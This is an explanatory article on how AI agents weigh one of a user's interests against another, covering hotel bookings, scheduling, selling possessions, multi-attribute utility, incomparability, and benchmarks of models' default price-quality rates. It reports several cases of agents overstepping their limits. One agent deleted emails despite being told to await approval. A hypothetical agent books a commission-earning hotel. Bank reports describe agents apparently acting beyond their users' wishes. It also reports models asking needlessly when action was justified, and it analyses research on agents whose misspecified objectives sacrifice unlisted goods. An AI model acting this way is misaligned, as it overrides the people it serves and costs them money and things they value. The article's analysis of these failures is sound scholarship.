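# Trading One of a User's Interests Against Another on the User's Behalf

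## What it means to trade one of a user's interests against another

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. It is now usually a large language model with access to other programs. It can pay for a hotel room, rearrange a calendar, sell a bicycle or clear a full hard drive. The person it acts for is the user, known as the principal in the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. These tasks usually affect more than one of the user's interests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing tasks to AI systems, treats balancing competing aims, including cost, privacy, quality and efficiency, as central to delegation. An agent often has to give up some of a user's money, time, privacy or belongings to get the same user something else, and often the user hasn't told it how much of one to give up for the other.

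A woman travelling to a conference in New York asks her agent for a room in midtown Manhattan with at least three stars, for less than $300 a night. Two hotels fit her request. One is a three-star in Hell's Kitchen at $148, which guests rate 8.0 out of 10. The other is a four-star by Times Square at $281, rated 8.2. The second costs $133 more a night and offers one more star, a guest rating 0.2 points higher and a different neighbourhood. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave this choice to a range of language models, and some chose the cheaper hotel while others chose the more expensive one.

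The same difficulty arises with time. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an hour this week for a call with a supplier. The week is nearly full, so the agent schedules the call during the user's Wednesday exercise hour and moves the exercise to dawn on Thursday. With possessions, the loss can be permanent. An agent asked to make room on a full laptop might delete files that nobody has opened for six years, and an agent asked to raise cash by selling unused things might sell a camera.

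The hotel errand has no neutral outcome, because whichever room the agent books, it decides how much the user's comfort is worth. By contrast, the agent could have left the exercise hour and the camera where they were while it reported back.

### The conditions, and cases that lack them

An agent makes an unasked trade-off when it trades one of a user's goods for another of that same user's goods, and the user has neither ordered nor approved the exchange. The agent must have a real choice, and no instruction may settle the trade-off rate, which is how much of one good the user would give up for one more unit of the other.

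Suppose that the agent serves a couple, and cancels his exercise hour so that she can take her call. He can fairly complain that he got nothing in return, and resolving this conflict between two people requires some view of what they owe each other. When the conference-goer pays the extra $133 and sleeps in the better bed herself, nobody else has a claim to weigh, so the only question is whether the bed is worth $133 to her. Real errands usually affect other people too (the supplier presumably also gains from the call), but moving the exercise hour still counts as trading one of the user's interests against another as long as the agent does it for the user's own gain.

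An agent doesn't trade one of a user's interests against another when it has no choice to make. If the conference-goer's employer pays for only one hotel, the agent books that hotel. She may end up with less comfort than she would have liked, but the agent didn't decide that. Similarly, if the maker of a calendar program has fixed a rule that calls always displace exercise, the maker made the trade, not the program. There is also no real choice when one option is at least as good in every respect. If the four-star room also cost $148, and she had no reason to prefer Hell's Kitchen, the agent could book it without sacrificing any of her interests.

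An instruction can settle the rate in more than one way. "The cheapest room with three stars or more" lets price decide. "I'd pay up to $100 extra a night for a fourth star" gives a number, and since the fourth star here costs $133, the agent should book the three-star. A spending limit does not settle the rate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes a sample conversation in which an assistant planning a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf and non-stop flights, and asks the user to confirm before it books. The $4,000 caps what the assistant may spend but does not settle whether a quieter hotel is worth another $60 a night. Non-stop usually means paying more to arrive sooner, and because the assistant states that assumption and waits for an answer, a user who says yes has approved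 that trade.

### Disloyalty, disobedience and error

Several other problems between users and agents look much the same from outside. Lawyers have studied disloyalty the most. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes the duty of loyalty as a duty to act in the beneficiary's interests and not to subordinate them to one's own or a third party's. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) imagine a travel agent that reserves a more expensive affiliated hotel and doesn't mention cheaper, better-reviewed ones. On a credit card statement, that booking could look identical to the conference-goer's $281 room. If the agent chose her room to earn a commission, she has a complaint even if she would happily have paid $281, but if it was only estimating what she would like, she can complain only that the estimate was bad.

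In a case of disobedience, the user has already decided how to trade her interests and the agent overrides her decision. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount how a security researcher at Meta told her agent, in February 2026, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails anyway, trading some of them for a tidier inbox when she had reserved that decision for herself. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of agents that can read a user's inbox and profile, describes a similar case in which the user asks for the most affordable fare to Chicago. An agent that knows nothing about the user returns a $91 economy ticket. An agent with access to private context can rank the options differently, to the user's disadvantage, even when prompted to act in the user's best interest. By asking for the most affordable fare, the user has already told the agent how to weigh price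 against other interests, so it doesn't have to guess.

An assistant can also make a plain error. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan for a user who wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. One way to tell an error from an unasked trade-off is to imagine users with different tastes and check whether the action would be right for any of them. Hardly any user would want a flight to Japan in order to make a cheesecake, whereas the $281 room is right for some travellers and wrong for others.

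The line between a trade-off and an error is not always clear. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his tastes well but didn't know he had the first snowboard, so the purchase was closer to an error. If it had known and still thought a spare was worth the money, it would have been making a trade-off.

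### Why loyalty and obedience leave the rate open

An agent that serves only the user and does exactly as the user says can still make the wrong trade between the user's interests. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people who delegate decisions to AI agents, uses notation that helps explain why. Let *U* be the user's actual welfare and *θ* the user's productivity, let *Û* and *θ̂* be the agent's representations of them, and let *b* be any independent objective in the agent's decisions, such as a platform's revenue. Delegation is faithful when *Û* = *U*, *θ̂* = *θ* and *b* = 0 throughout. Loyalty secures only *b* = 0, so a completely loyal agent can still act in good faith on a mistaken representation of the user's welfare (*Û* ≠ *U*).

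Obedience fills the gap only as far as the instructions reach. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a person, turns five duties from agency law into events that a program can check:

- loyalty, which there means never binding the user to terms worse than the user's limit;
- obedience to the authority the user has granted;
- confidentiality;
- candour;
- diligence.

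The duties on that list don't determine which room the conference-goer's agent should book. Both rooms are under her limit and within the agent's authority, and it can book either without leaking a secret, lying or slacking. Some lawyers would ask for more than this. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) holds that loyalty goes beyond helpfulness in the sense of following directions. That seems right, but a wider duty to pursue her benefit still requires some view of whether the $133 or the better room benefits her more.

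OpenAI's rules have the same gap. The *Model Spec* forbids OpenAI's models to pursue their own aims or seek revenue for the company, and requires them to stay within the agreed scope of a task, even when going beyond it would seem to serve the user. But OpenAI acknowledges that the preferred balance between side effects, cost, speed and quality is sometimes unclear. Its models should then clarify it when practical, and otherwise make reasonable assumptions, starting from the idea that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. This is probably fine for trivial matters. In the hotel example, though, a traveller trying to save money and one who sleeps badly in cheap rooms get the same booking.

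Better inference could solve part of the problem. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests of how agents and users work together, separates preferences that a user holds but has not mentioned, such as a shoe size, from preferences that the user forms or notices only on seeing what is available. An agent can learn the first kind by asking, but it has to show the user the relevant facts before it can learn the second. The conference-goer may have no view about a fourth star until she sees that it costs $133 a night, and until then even a perfect reading of her mind would not reveal a rate at which she would trade money for it.

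### Instruction, preference and interest

In everyday talk, "what the user wants" can refer to the user's instructions, preferences or interests, which can differ. An instruction is what the user has told the agent to do. A preference is what the user would choose over something else, whether or not they have said so. An interest is what is good for the user, whether or not they want it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes finer distinctions, separating the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from those the person would have if rational and informed.

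The agent can end up with a different time for the supplier call depending on whether it follows the user's instruction, preference or interest. Suppose the user has said, "Put it in the first free hour this week." The first free hour is seven on Wednesday morning, so under the instruction the agent would book the call then. But the user hates early calls, and for ten weeks running has skipped exercise whenever work needed the evening, so under the user's preference the agent would take the exercise hour. A doctor has also told the user, after some heart trouble, to exercise regularly and sleep more. If the agent followed the user's interest, it would keep the call out of both the early morning and the evening and offer the supplier Friday afternoon.

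The user has settled the matter with that instruction, so an agent that picks Friday without saying so is disobeying, even if it means well. The agent may still point out the conflict. But if the instruction were only "find an hour this week", all three slots would satisfy it. The user's preference and interest would then favor different slots, and the user would not have said which should decide.

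A user's goals and preferences are hard to infer from behaviour. Ten skipped sessions might show that the user cares more about work than about exercise, or that the user gives in to pressure and regrets it. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals fit the same observed behaviour, and that people also choose things that harm them through ignorance, addiction or impatience. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be adaptive, meaning that people want less because they have learned to expect less. An agent that looks to the user's interests instead avoids these problems but still has to make trade-offs, because on most accounts a person's interests have several parts, including health, security and social ties. It would have to weigh the evening call, which serves the user's livelihood, against the exercise, which serves the user's heart.

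*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, lists five things the model should attend to and balance appropriately: a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It gives no weights for these, and it is hard to see how it could.

People have faced this choice before as surrogates, who decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Two standards guide them. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the patient would have decided, and under best interests, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient.

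### Agents with the power to pay

When AI systems only gave advice, the user still made the exchange, if only by clicking "buy". Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have built agents into browsers and apps, and Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how such agents can complete purchases with the user's stored payment details. In *Project Deal*, which began in December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and buy and at what prices. The agents did not consult them again. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. The asking prices were a kind of instruction, but the agents had to decide whatever the interviews had missed. Anthropic said the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy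 agents.

Financial firms have begun to restrict what agents can do with customers' money. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but leave the risk with the customer. These controls cap how much an agent can lose, but the agent still decides how to trade off the user's interests within them.

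Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios in October 2026, that major US banks had detected AI agents from outside companies operating in customers' accounts. According to her sources, who were mostly unnamed, customers had mostly given the agents their login and permission, which breaks most banks' rules but doesn't go against the customer's wishes. In other instances, the sources said, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of what their users had told them. Many banks, however, cannot tell whether a user directed what an agent does in an account, and a spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the report, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Mills describes no individual transaction, so we can't tell from her report whether any of these agents traded one of a customer's interests for another, misread an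 instruction or did what the customer had asked.

The banks' difficulty arises partly because an agent logs in with the user's own credentials and so looks like the user. A bank that sees a $281 hotel charge cannot tell whether the customer picked the room, approved it, or never learned that another was available for $148.

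## How much of one good is worth how much of another

Whether the $281 room was worth buying depends on how much more the traveller would pay for a better room. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two American decision analysts, set out the standard way to write down such exchanges in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their subject, multi-attribute utility theory, treats an option as a bundle of attributes, which are measurable features the person cares about, such as price or guest rating. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002), Keeney calls the rates at which a person would exchange one attribute for another "value trade-offs" and identifies 12 mistakes that often stop people from stating useful ones.

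The usual formula is the additive value function. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, describes it as the most common model in this kind of analysis:

*v*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the option's level on attribute 1, and *v*₁ turns that level into a score between 0, for the worst level under consideration, and 1, for the best. The weights *w* add up to 1. The trade-off rate between two attributes is the ratio of their marginal values, meaning how much *v* rises with one more unit of each:

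rate = *w*₁*v*₁′(*x*₁) / *w*₂*v*₂′(*x*₂)

If one more guest rating point adds 0.125 to *v* and one more dollar saved adds 0.0025, a rating point is worth 0.125 / 0.0025 = $50.

The rate at which a user would trade one good for another can change with how much of each they already have. Going from a rating of 6 to 7 may be worth more than going from 9 to 10, and a dollar matters more to someone who has few left. Adding the scores together also assumes that the rate between any two attributes stays the same whatever the others are. That assumption is wrong when the value of one good depends on another. For example, a late check-out is worth a lot to someone with an evening flight but nothing to someone who leaves at dawn.

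### Why a weight needs a range

People often say "price and rating are equally important to me". An agent could turn that into two weights of 0.5, but it can't work out how many dollars a rating point is worth until it knows what range each weight covers. Suppose the agent is looking at hotels that cost between $100 and $300, with ratings between 6 and 10. Equal weights then make $200 worth four points, or $50 a point. Once the agent has narrowed the search to the two New York hotels, the ranges shrink to $133 and 0.2 points, and equal weights make a point worth $665. The user hasn't changed her mind, but an agent that kept the old weights would now value a rating point about thirteen times as highly.

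To keep her rate at $50, the agent must multiply each weight by the new range divided by the old one. The weight on rating falls to 0.5 × 0.2/4 = 0.025 and the weight on price to 0.5 × 133/200 = 0.3325. Rescaled to add to 1, the weights are about 0.07 and 0.93, and the cheaper room scores much higher on price and rating alone.

People tend not to make this correction themselves. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range, although in theory they should. Swing weights make the range part of the question. An analyst asks the person to imagine an option that is at its worst on every attribute, then to say which attribute she would most like to swing from worst to best, and how much the other swings are worth by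 comparison. INCOSE considers it a mistake not to use swing weights, and warns that engineers who don't use them may select poor designs.

An analyst can also ask people to rate whole exchanges. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, gives the example of paying $100 to cut one's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, or $10 million per death avoided. He notes that such ratings are useful if the trade-offs don't depend on irrelevant factors such as the range of values being compared. The weight given to a good should change with that range so that its rate of exchange stays the same. An agent that wants a rate would therefore do better to ask "How much more a night would you pay for a hotel rated one point higher?" than to ask how important ratings are.

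### Working through the two hotels

If the 0.2-point difference in rating were all that mattered besides price, the dearer room would be right only for someone who would pay more than $133 / 0.2 = $665 a night for one more point. Few people would, but the room also has a fourth star and a different address. Let *r* be what a rating point is worth to her in dollars a night, *s* what the fourth star is worth, and *l* what it is worth to be by Times Square instead of in Hell's Kitchen. The dearer room is right when

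0.2*r* + *s* + *l* > 133

The value of *l* can be negative, since some people would pay to sleep further from Times Square. The rating rate that she would need falls quickly once the star counts for something:

| Worth of the fourth star | Worth of being by Times Square | The dearer room is right if a rating point is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $665 |
| $100 | $0 | $165 |
| $100 | $20 | $65 |
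| $100 | –$40 | $365 |

The sum may count some things twice. Guests probably give higher ratings to hotels with better rooms and more convenient locations, so part of what she pays for in *s* and *l* may already be included in *r*. An agent that treats the three as separate goods would then favor the more expensive room without good reason.

*Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020) describes a way to decide without writing down weights. Its first example is a traveller who wants the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco and only has to find the lowest fare. Choosing is harder with several objectives, and *Even Swaps* attributes this less to the number of trade-offs than to the different bases of comparison, which range from exact numbers to descriptions such as "red" and "blue". Aalto University's *Smart Choices* summarises each swap as making two options equal on one attribute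 and compensating for the change on another. The person can then leave the equal attribute out of the comparison.

The traveller could start with the Hell's Kitchen room at $148 and imagine the same hotel by Times Square. She says she would pay $20 more for that location, so she is indifferent between the real room and the imaginary one at $168. Raising the imaginary room's rating from 8.0 to 8.2 is worth $10 to her, and a fourth star is worth $100, which brings its price to $278. It now matches the more expensive hotel on location, rating and stars, but that hotel costs $281, so she should take the Hell's Kitchen room. If she had said $25 for the location, the more expensive hotel would have been the better choice. The method breaks the decision into judgements small enough for her to make, but she still has to make them, and when the difference is this small she could easily get a different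 answer tomorrow.

### When the agent needs no rate

An agent doesn't need to work out the user's exact rates when one room is at least as good in every respect and better in some, which decision theorists call dominance, or when every rate the user might plausibly hold leads to the same action. Suppose the agent knows from past bookings that the traveller has never valued a fourth star at more than $80, a rating point at more than $100 or a better address at more than $20. The more expensive room is then worth at most $80 + (0.2 × $100) + $20 = $120 more to her, but it costs $133 more, so the agent can book the cheaper room without knowing her exact rates.

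*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a test. A program works out which actions are acceptable under each set of preferences that fits what the model knows. If one action is acceptable under every set, the model should act. If every set has an acceptable action but they don't all share one, it should ask. If no action satisfies the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. The tasks are allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two sides of a market. These are all decisions for groups, but the rule works the same way when the uncertainty is about one person's rates.

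In one task, four residents have to share an apartment and want to minimise the worst rank that any of them gives it. With everyone's full ranking, apartment 1 wins. If the model doesn't know whether the first resident prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1, apartment 1 still wins either way, so it should act. If it doesn't know whether that resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, the winner depends on the answer, so it should ask. Li and colleagues built their tasks in pairs like this one, in which something is missing both times but matters only once, and gave 4,320 of them to four models:

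| Model | Decisions correct | Both decisions in a pair correct | Both correct, pairs with a missing preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 87.2% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the failures by GPT-6-Astra (303 of 321) and Claude-5-Sonnet (468 of 551) came from intervening when action was already justified. The models also had to supply a valid action, question or repair, and GPT-6-Astra passed this check only 50.8% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of its judgement, because the original prompts had not spelled out the format that the checker expected. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, specifying the format clearly raised the pass rate to 94.4%. When the researchers also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, GPT-6-Astra's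 share of correct pairs rose from 85.7% to 95.2%, and Claude-5-Sonnet's from 74.1% to 88.7%. Writing out the possibilities seems to help a model see when the same action is best under every preference.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found the opposite failing in somewhat older models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B). In one of their tasks, the model is given a person's ranking of single items and has to say which of two bundles the person prefers. Suppose someone choosing a hotel ranks a fourth star first, then a good location, then a high guest rating, then free breakfast. The ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have the star and the breakfast or the location and the rating, because it doesn't show how much more they value one item than another.

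All four models were right every time when a complete, strict ranking of the items settled which bundle was better. When the ranking left the question open, the correct answer was that nobody can tell. GPT-5.2 gave that answer 17% of the time, and the other three never did. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had 20 items. This amounts to a trade-off rate with no upper limit, since no quantity of lesser goods can make up for losing the top one. The models rarely said they were assuming this. Letting them write code didn't help, because they wrote the same assumption into the program.

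Newer models ask too much, while older ones assume too much. Part of this difference may be progress, but the prompts probably explain a lot of it. Li and colleagues told their models that they could ask, while Hosseini and colleagues mostly used open questions that gave no hint that the answer might be unknowable. In a different task, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a chain of stated comparisons linked two items. When they added a "not enough information" option, all four models became nearly perfect at spotting pairs with no link, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet's accuracy on linked pairs fell from 100% to 33%. A developer who tells an agent that it may ask can expect more questions, both necessary and unnecessary, but how much each one burdens the user is a separate calculation.

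### Goods that may have no rate between them

In all of these tests, the preference exists but is hidden from the model. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of goods have no exchange rate. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The main support for this view is the small-improvement argument. Suppose an agent raising cash for a user finds a buyer who offers $400 for her late father's camera.

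1. For her, $400 is not better than the camera, and the camera is not better than $400.
2. $410 is better than $400.
3. $410 is not better than the camera.
4. If $400 and the camera were equally good, anything better than $400 would also be better than the camera.

If the camera and $400 were equally good, premises 2 and 4 would imply that $410 is better than the camera, which contradicts premise 3. So the camera is neither better than $400, nor worse, nor equally good. A trade-off rate would require a price at which she is exactly indifferent, and the argument gives reason to think there is none.

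Ruth Chang accepts the argument but not Raz's conclusion. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she holds that such options are comparable by a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her reasoning, applied to the camera, would start with an offer of $1, which is clearly worse than the camera. If the offer then rises a dollar at a time, it's hard to believe that any single dollar makes the two incomparable, so the camera and $400 must still be comparable, even though none of the usual three relations holds.

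A common reply targets premises 1 and 3. The camera may be worth exactly $437 to her without her knowing it, and when she says that $410 isn't better, she may only mean that she isn't sure. John Broome has defended a different reply, that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. On his view it is indeterminate whether $410 is better than the camera, so premise 3 is not plainly true. Chang answers that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and lose nothing, whereas someone who sold the camera on a coin toss would feel that something had been left unresolved. But not knowing the answer can feel the same as there being no answer, so Chang's argument is unlikely to persuade someone who already favours the first reply.

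These views mostly have the same implications for an agent deciding whether to accept an offer. Within some range of prices, perhaps $200 to $900, what the agent knows about her doesn't settle whether to sell, and it has no justification for selling. The views differ on what she does when the agent asks her. If she has a hidden price, more reflection might uncover it. If the camera and the money are on a par, she is making a decision rather than reporting an existing rate, and an agent that treats her answer as a measurement may mistakenly apply it to the next heirloom.

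Treating "neither is better" as indifference is also risky over several exchanges. Suppose the agent swaps $410 of her money for the camera, then later swaps the camera for $400, each time because neither option is better. She now has $10 less, though neither swap looked like a loss. An agent can avoid this if it remembers what it has given up and refuses to end with something worse than any of it.

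### Preferences that the user has not formed yet

A user may also lack a rate simply because she has never thought about it. As the previous section mentioned, people form some preferences only once they see what is available. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tried to measure how well agents help people form such preferences.

Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from the economics of information. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as size or price, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an experience feature, and they need an explanation before they can judge a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. To check that people differ in this way, the team asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation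 for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone.

The CoShop benchmark uses simulated shoppers who begin with only a few formed preferences. An agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed during the conversation. The pair succeeds if the real customer being simulated bought that item or rated it highly.

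Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it worked with a shopper who had to form them. None of the five models succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues, and none drew out more than 54% of the shopper's preferences. GPT-5.2 asked plenty of questions, a median of nine, but a fifth of them asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. The models showed many examples but tended to describe them using features the shopper had already mentioned, and none volunteered technical explanations. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the shopper's purchase or rating history hardly helped.

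These results probably understate the difficulty for trade-offs. Each simulated shopper starts with a target item, so every preference already has a correct value for the agent to discover. Saracay and colleagues also assume that one example or explanation is enough to form a preference, and that the shopper never revises it. A real traveller who has just learned that a fourth star costs $133 has no target item. She has to work out what she is willing to pay, and the facts the agent chose to show her may influence her answer. The preferences in CoShop also concern single features, such as a price under $50 or a certain neckline, rather than how much of one feature to give up for another.

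### When the objective leaves out a good

Users can also forget to mention something they care about a great deal. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point to evidence that people often choose badly because they pursue objectives they would not put first on reflection, and that firms often weigh too few criteria. An agent that treats a user's list of goals as complete gives the missing good a weight of zero, so it will give up any amount of that good for the smallest gain in something on the list.

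*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and whose utility *U* rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point, having more of one means having less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's objective rises with *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and does not depend on the rest. The agent keeps changing the world as long as it can raise its objective.

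Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level. The agent would not stop while some of an omitted good was left, because it could score higher by taking a little of that good away and using the freed resources to increase a good on its list.

Take a user with 100 waking hours a week, *x* of them free for work and *y* for everything else, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Let her utility be *U* = √*x* + √*y*. She starts with 30 hours for work and 70 for the rest, which gives *U* ≈ 13.8, and tells her calendar agent to free up time for work. At first this helps, because an extra hour for work is worth about 1.5 hours of other time to her, and the agent takes only one hour of other time to provide it. *U* peaks at about 14.1 when she has 50 hours for each. At 70 hours for work, *U* is back to 13.8. When the agent finishes, all 100 hours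 are for work and *U* is 10, which is lower than if the agent had done nothing.

The first theorem doesn't guarantee that outcome. If she cared three times as much about work time, with *U* = 3√*x* + √*y*, she would go from about 24.8 to 30 and be better off, although still short of her best possible week. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when the damage has no limit. However low a level of utility we choose, the agent will end up below it if the floor of an omitted good is low enough, provided that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. They show that this condition holds when, among other things, each extra unit of a good matters less the more of it the person has. In the calendar example, her loss is limited because hours can't fall below zero, but a person can sink much further into debt or ill health.

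*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the best-known example of an omitted good. A robot is told to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the quickest path. The robot knocks the vase over because its objective doesn't include it, and so trades the vase for a few seconds. An agent makes the same kind of trade when it deletes old photographs from a full laptop because the user asked only for free space.

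Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, so any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. This would save the vase. In the calendar example, it would also stop the agent from doing anything, because extra work hours can only come from the other 70, so the user would never reach the better week at 50 and 50. They add that it is hard to protect a large set of goods that nobody has listed.

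The other remedy is for the person to step in at regular intervals and change the objective or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing if the agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain, because the only safe policy is then to switch it off at once. But if the agent wastes nothing and works slowly enough, the person can name the goods that matter most at the margin, let it improve those a little, and review. Each round then leaves the person better off. When the two remedies are combined, the person names the goods that matter most and least at the margin in each round, and the agent trades between those while leaving the rest alone. This provably reaches the best possible state, which for the calendar is 50 hours each.

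To use this method, though, the person has to know at every review which good matters most at the margin. Someone who has not yet decided how much rest is worth how much work can't say when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to later work.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask whether such scenarios are easy to avoid, which they say earlier work left unclear. They study an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and give conditions under which a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. The calendar example shows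 the same pattern on a small scale, since an agent able to move only 20 hours would have stopped at her best week.

Both results depend on the strong assumptions that the objective never changes and that the agent pursues it as far as it can. The first theorem also assumes that every good competes with every other, so the agent can always gain by giving up more of the one nobody mentioned. A vase in a far corner of the room is safe, because breaking it would not move the box any faster. Booking one hotel room is far from these conditions, because the agent makes a single choice and stops. A standing instruction such as "keep my costs down" comes closer, since the agent applies it every week and may find a little more of something else to give up each time.

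## The trade-offs that current AI agents make by default

A model's default preference is the trade-off rate it applies when the user hasn't given one. The model's maker may never have chosen this rate, and the user sees only what the agent buys or books. Researchers can still estimate the rate by giving the model many choices between the same kinds of goods and recording what it gives up each time.

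The choice between Hell's Kitchen and Times Square comes from such a test. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma3 27B and three GPT models (GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini) took the $148 room, while Phi-4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Gemma3 4B took the one at $281. A single choice doesn't show the rate at which a model trades one interest against another, because a model that took the more expensive room may have favoured the star, the rating or the address, or may pick whichever option comes second. Kireyev therefore gave 28 models from eight companies a set of 3,600 choices.

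### Estimating a rate from bookings

The choices come from 179 real New York hotels, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half the tasks offer two rooms and half offer three. The same hotels appear several times, each time with a new price, new cancellation and breakfast terms and a slightly different guest rating. Each task is also repeated with the rooms in a different order. The model has to book a room for one night and answer with a letter, and the prompt contains no information about the guest.

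Kireyev then fits a logit model, a standard way of working back from choices to preferences. For two rooms, it works like this:

1. Each room gets a score, *s* = *g* × rating − *b* × ln(price) + …, where *g* and *b* are unknown weights and the dots stand for stars, room type and other features. Because of the logarithm, an extra $50 matters more on a $100 room than on an $800 one.
2. The probability that the model books the first room is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* + *s*₁ − *s*₂))). The constant *c* picks up any habit of choosing whatever comes first. If *c* is 0, two rooms with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A room that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance.
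3. A computer finds the weights that make the model's actual bookings most probable.
4. At a price *p*, one more dollar lowers the score by about *b*/*p*, and one more rating point raises it by *g*. A rating point is therefore worth (*g*/*b*) × *p* dollars.

Kireyev evaluates the last formula at a price of $250. In one batch of tasks, Gemma3 27B had a rating weight of 3.45 and a price weight of 4.12, so a rating point was worth 3.45/4.12 × $250 = $209.

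Dividing one weight by the other also removes the effect of how consistently a model chooses. The more consistent its choices, the larger all its weights are, whether it prefers cheap rooms or good ones. More capable models chose more consistently, but their capability did not predict whether they favored cheaper rooms or better ones.

### What the models would pay for a better room

Kireyev could estimate the rate reliably for 20 of the 28 models. The table gives eight of these rates, and the last column shows each one applied to the 0.2-point difference in rating between the two hotels in the conference-goer's search.

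| Model | Worth of one rating point, at $250 a night | Worth of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 | $21 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | $119 | $24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $139 | $28 |
| Gemma3 27B | $210 | $42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 | $44 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 | $100 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 | $214 |

The highest rate is about 16 times the lowest. At Phi-4 Mini's rate, the rating alone would justify the extra $133, even without the fourth star, whereas at GPT-5.4's rate it would take another $112 worth of advantages. On identical two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Phi-4 Mini is a small model that few people would trust to spend their money, but even the most consistent models ranged from $247 to $346.

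Knowing which company made a model doesn't help much in predicting how it trades price against rating. Within the GPT-5.4 line, the value of one hotel rating point rises from $107 for the full model to $222 for Mini and $500 for Nano. A developer who switches to a smaller version to save on running costs may therefore also change how much the user pays for hotels.

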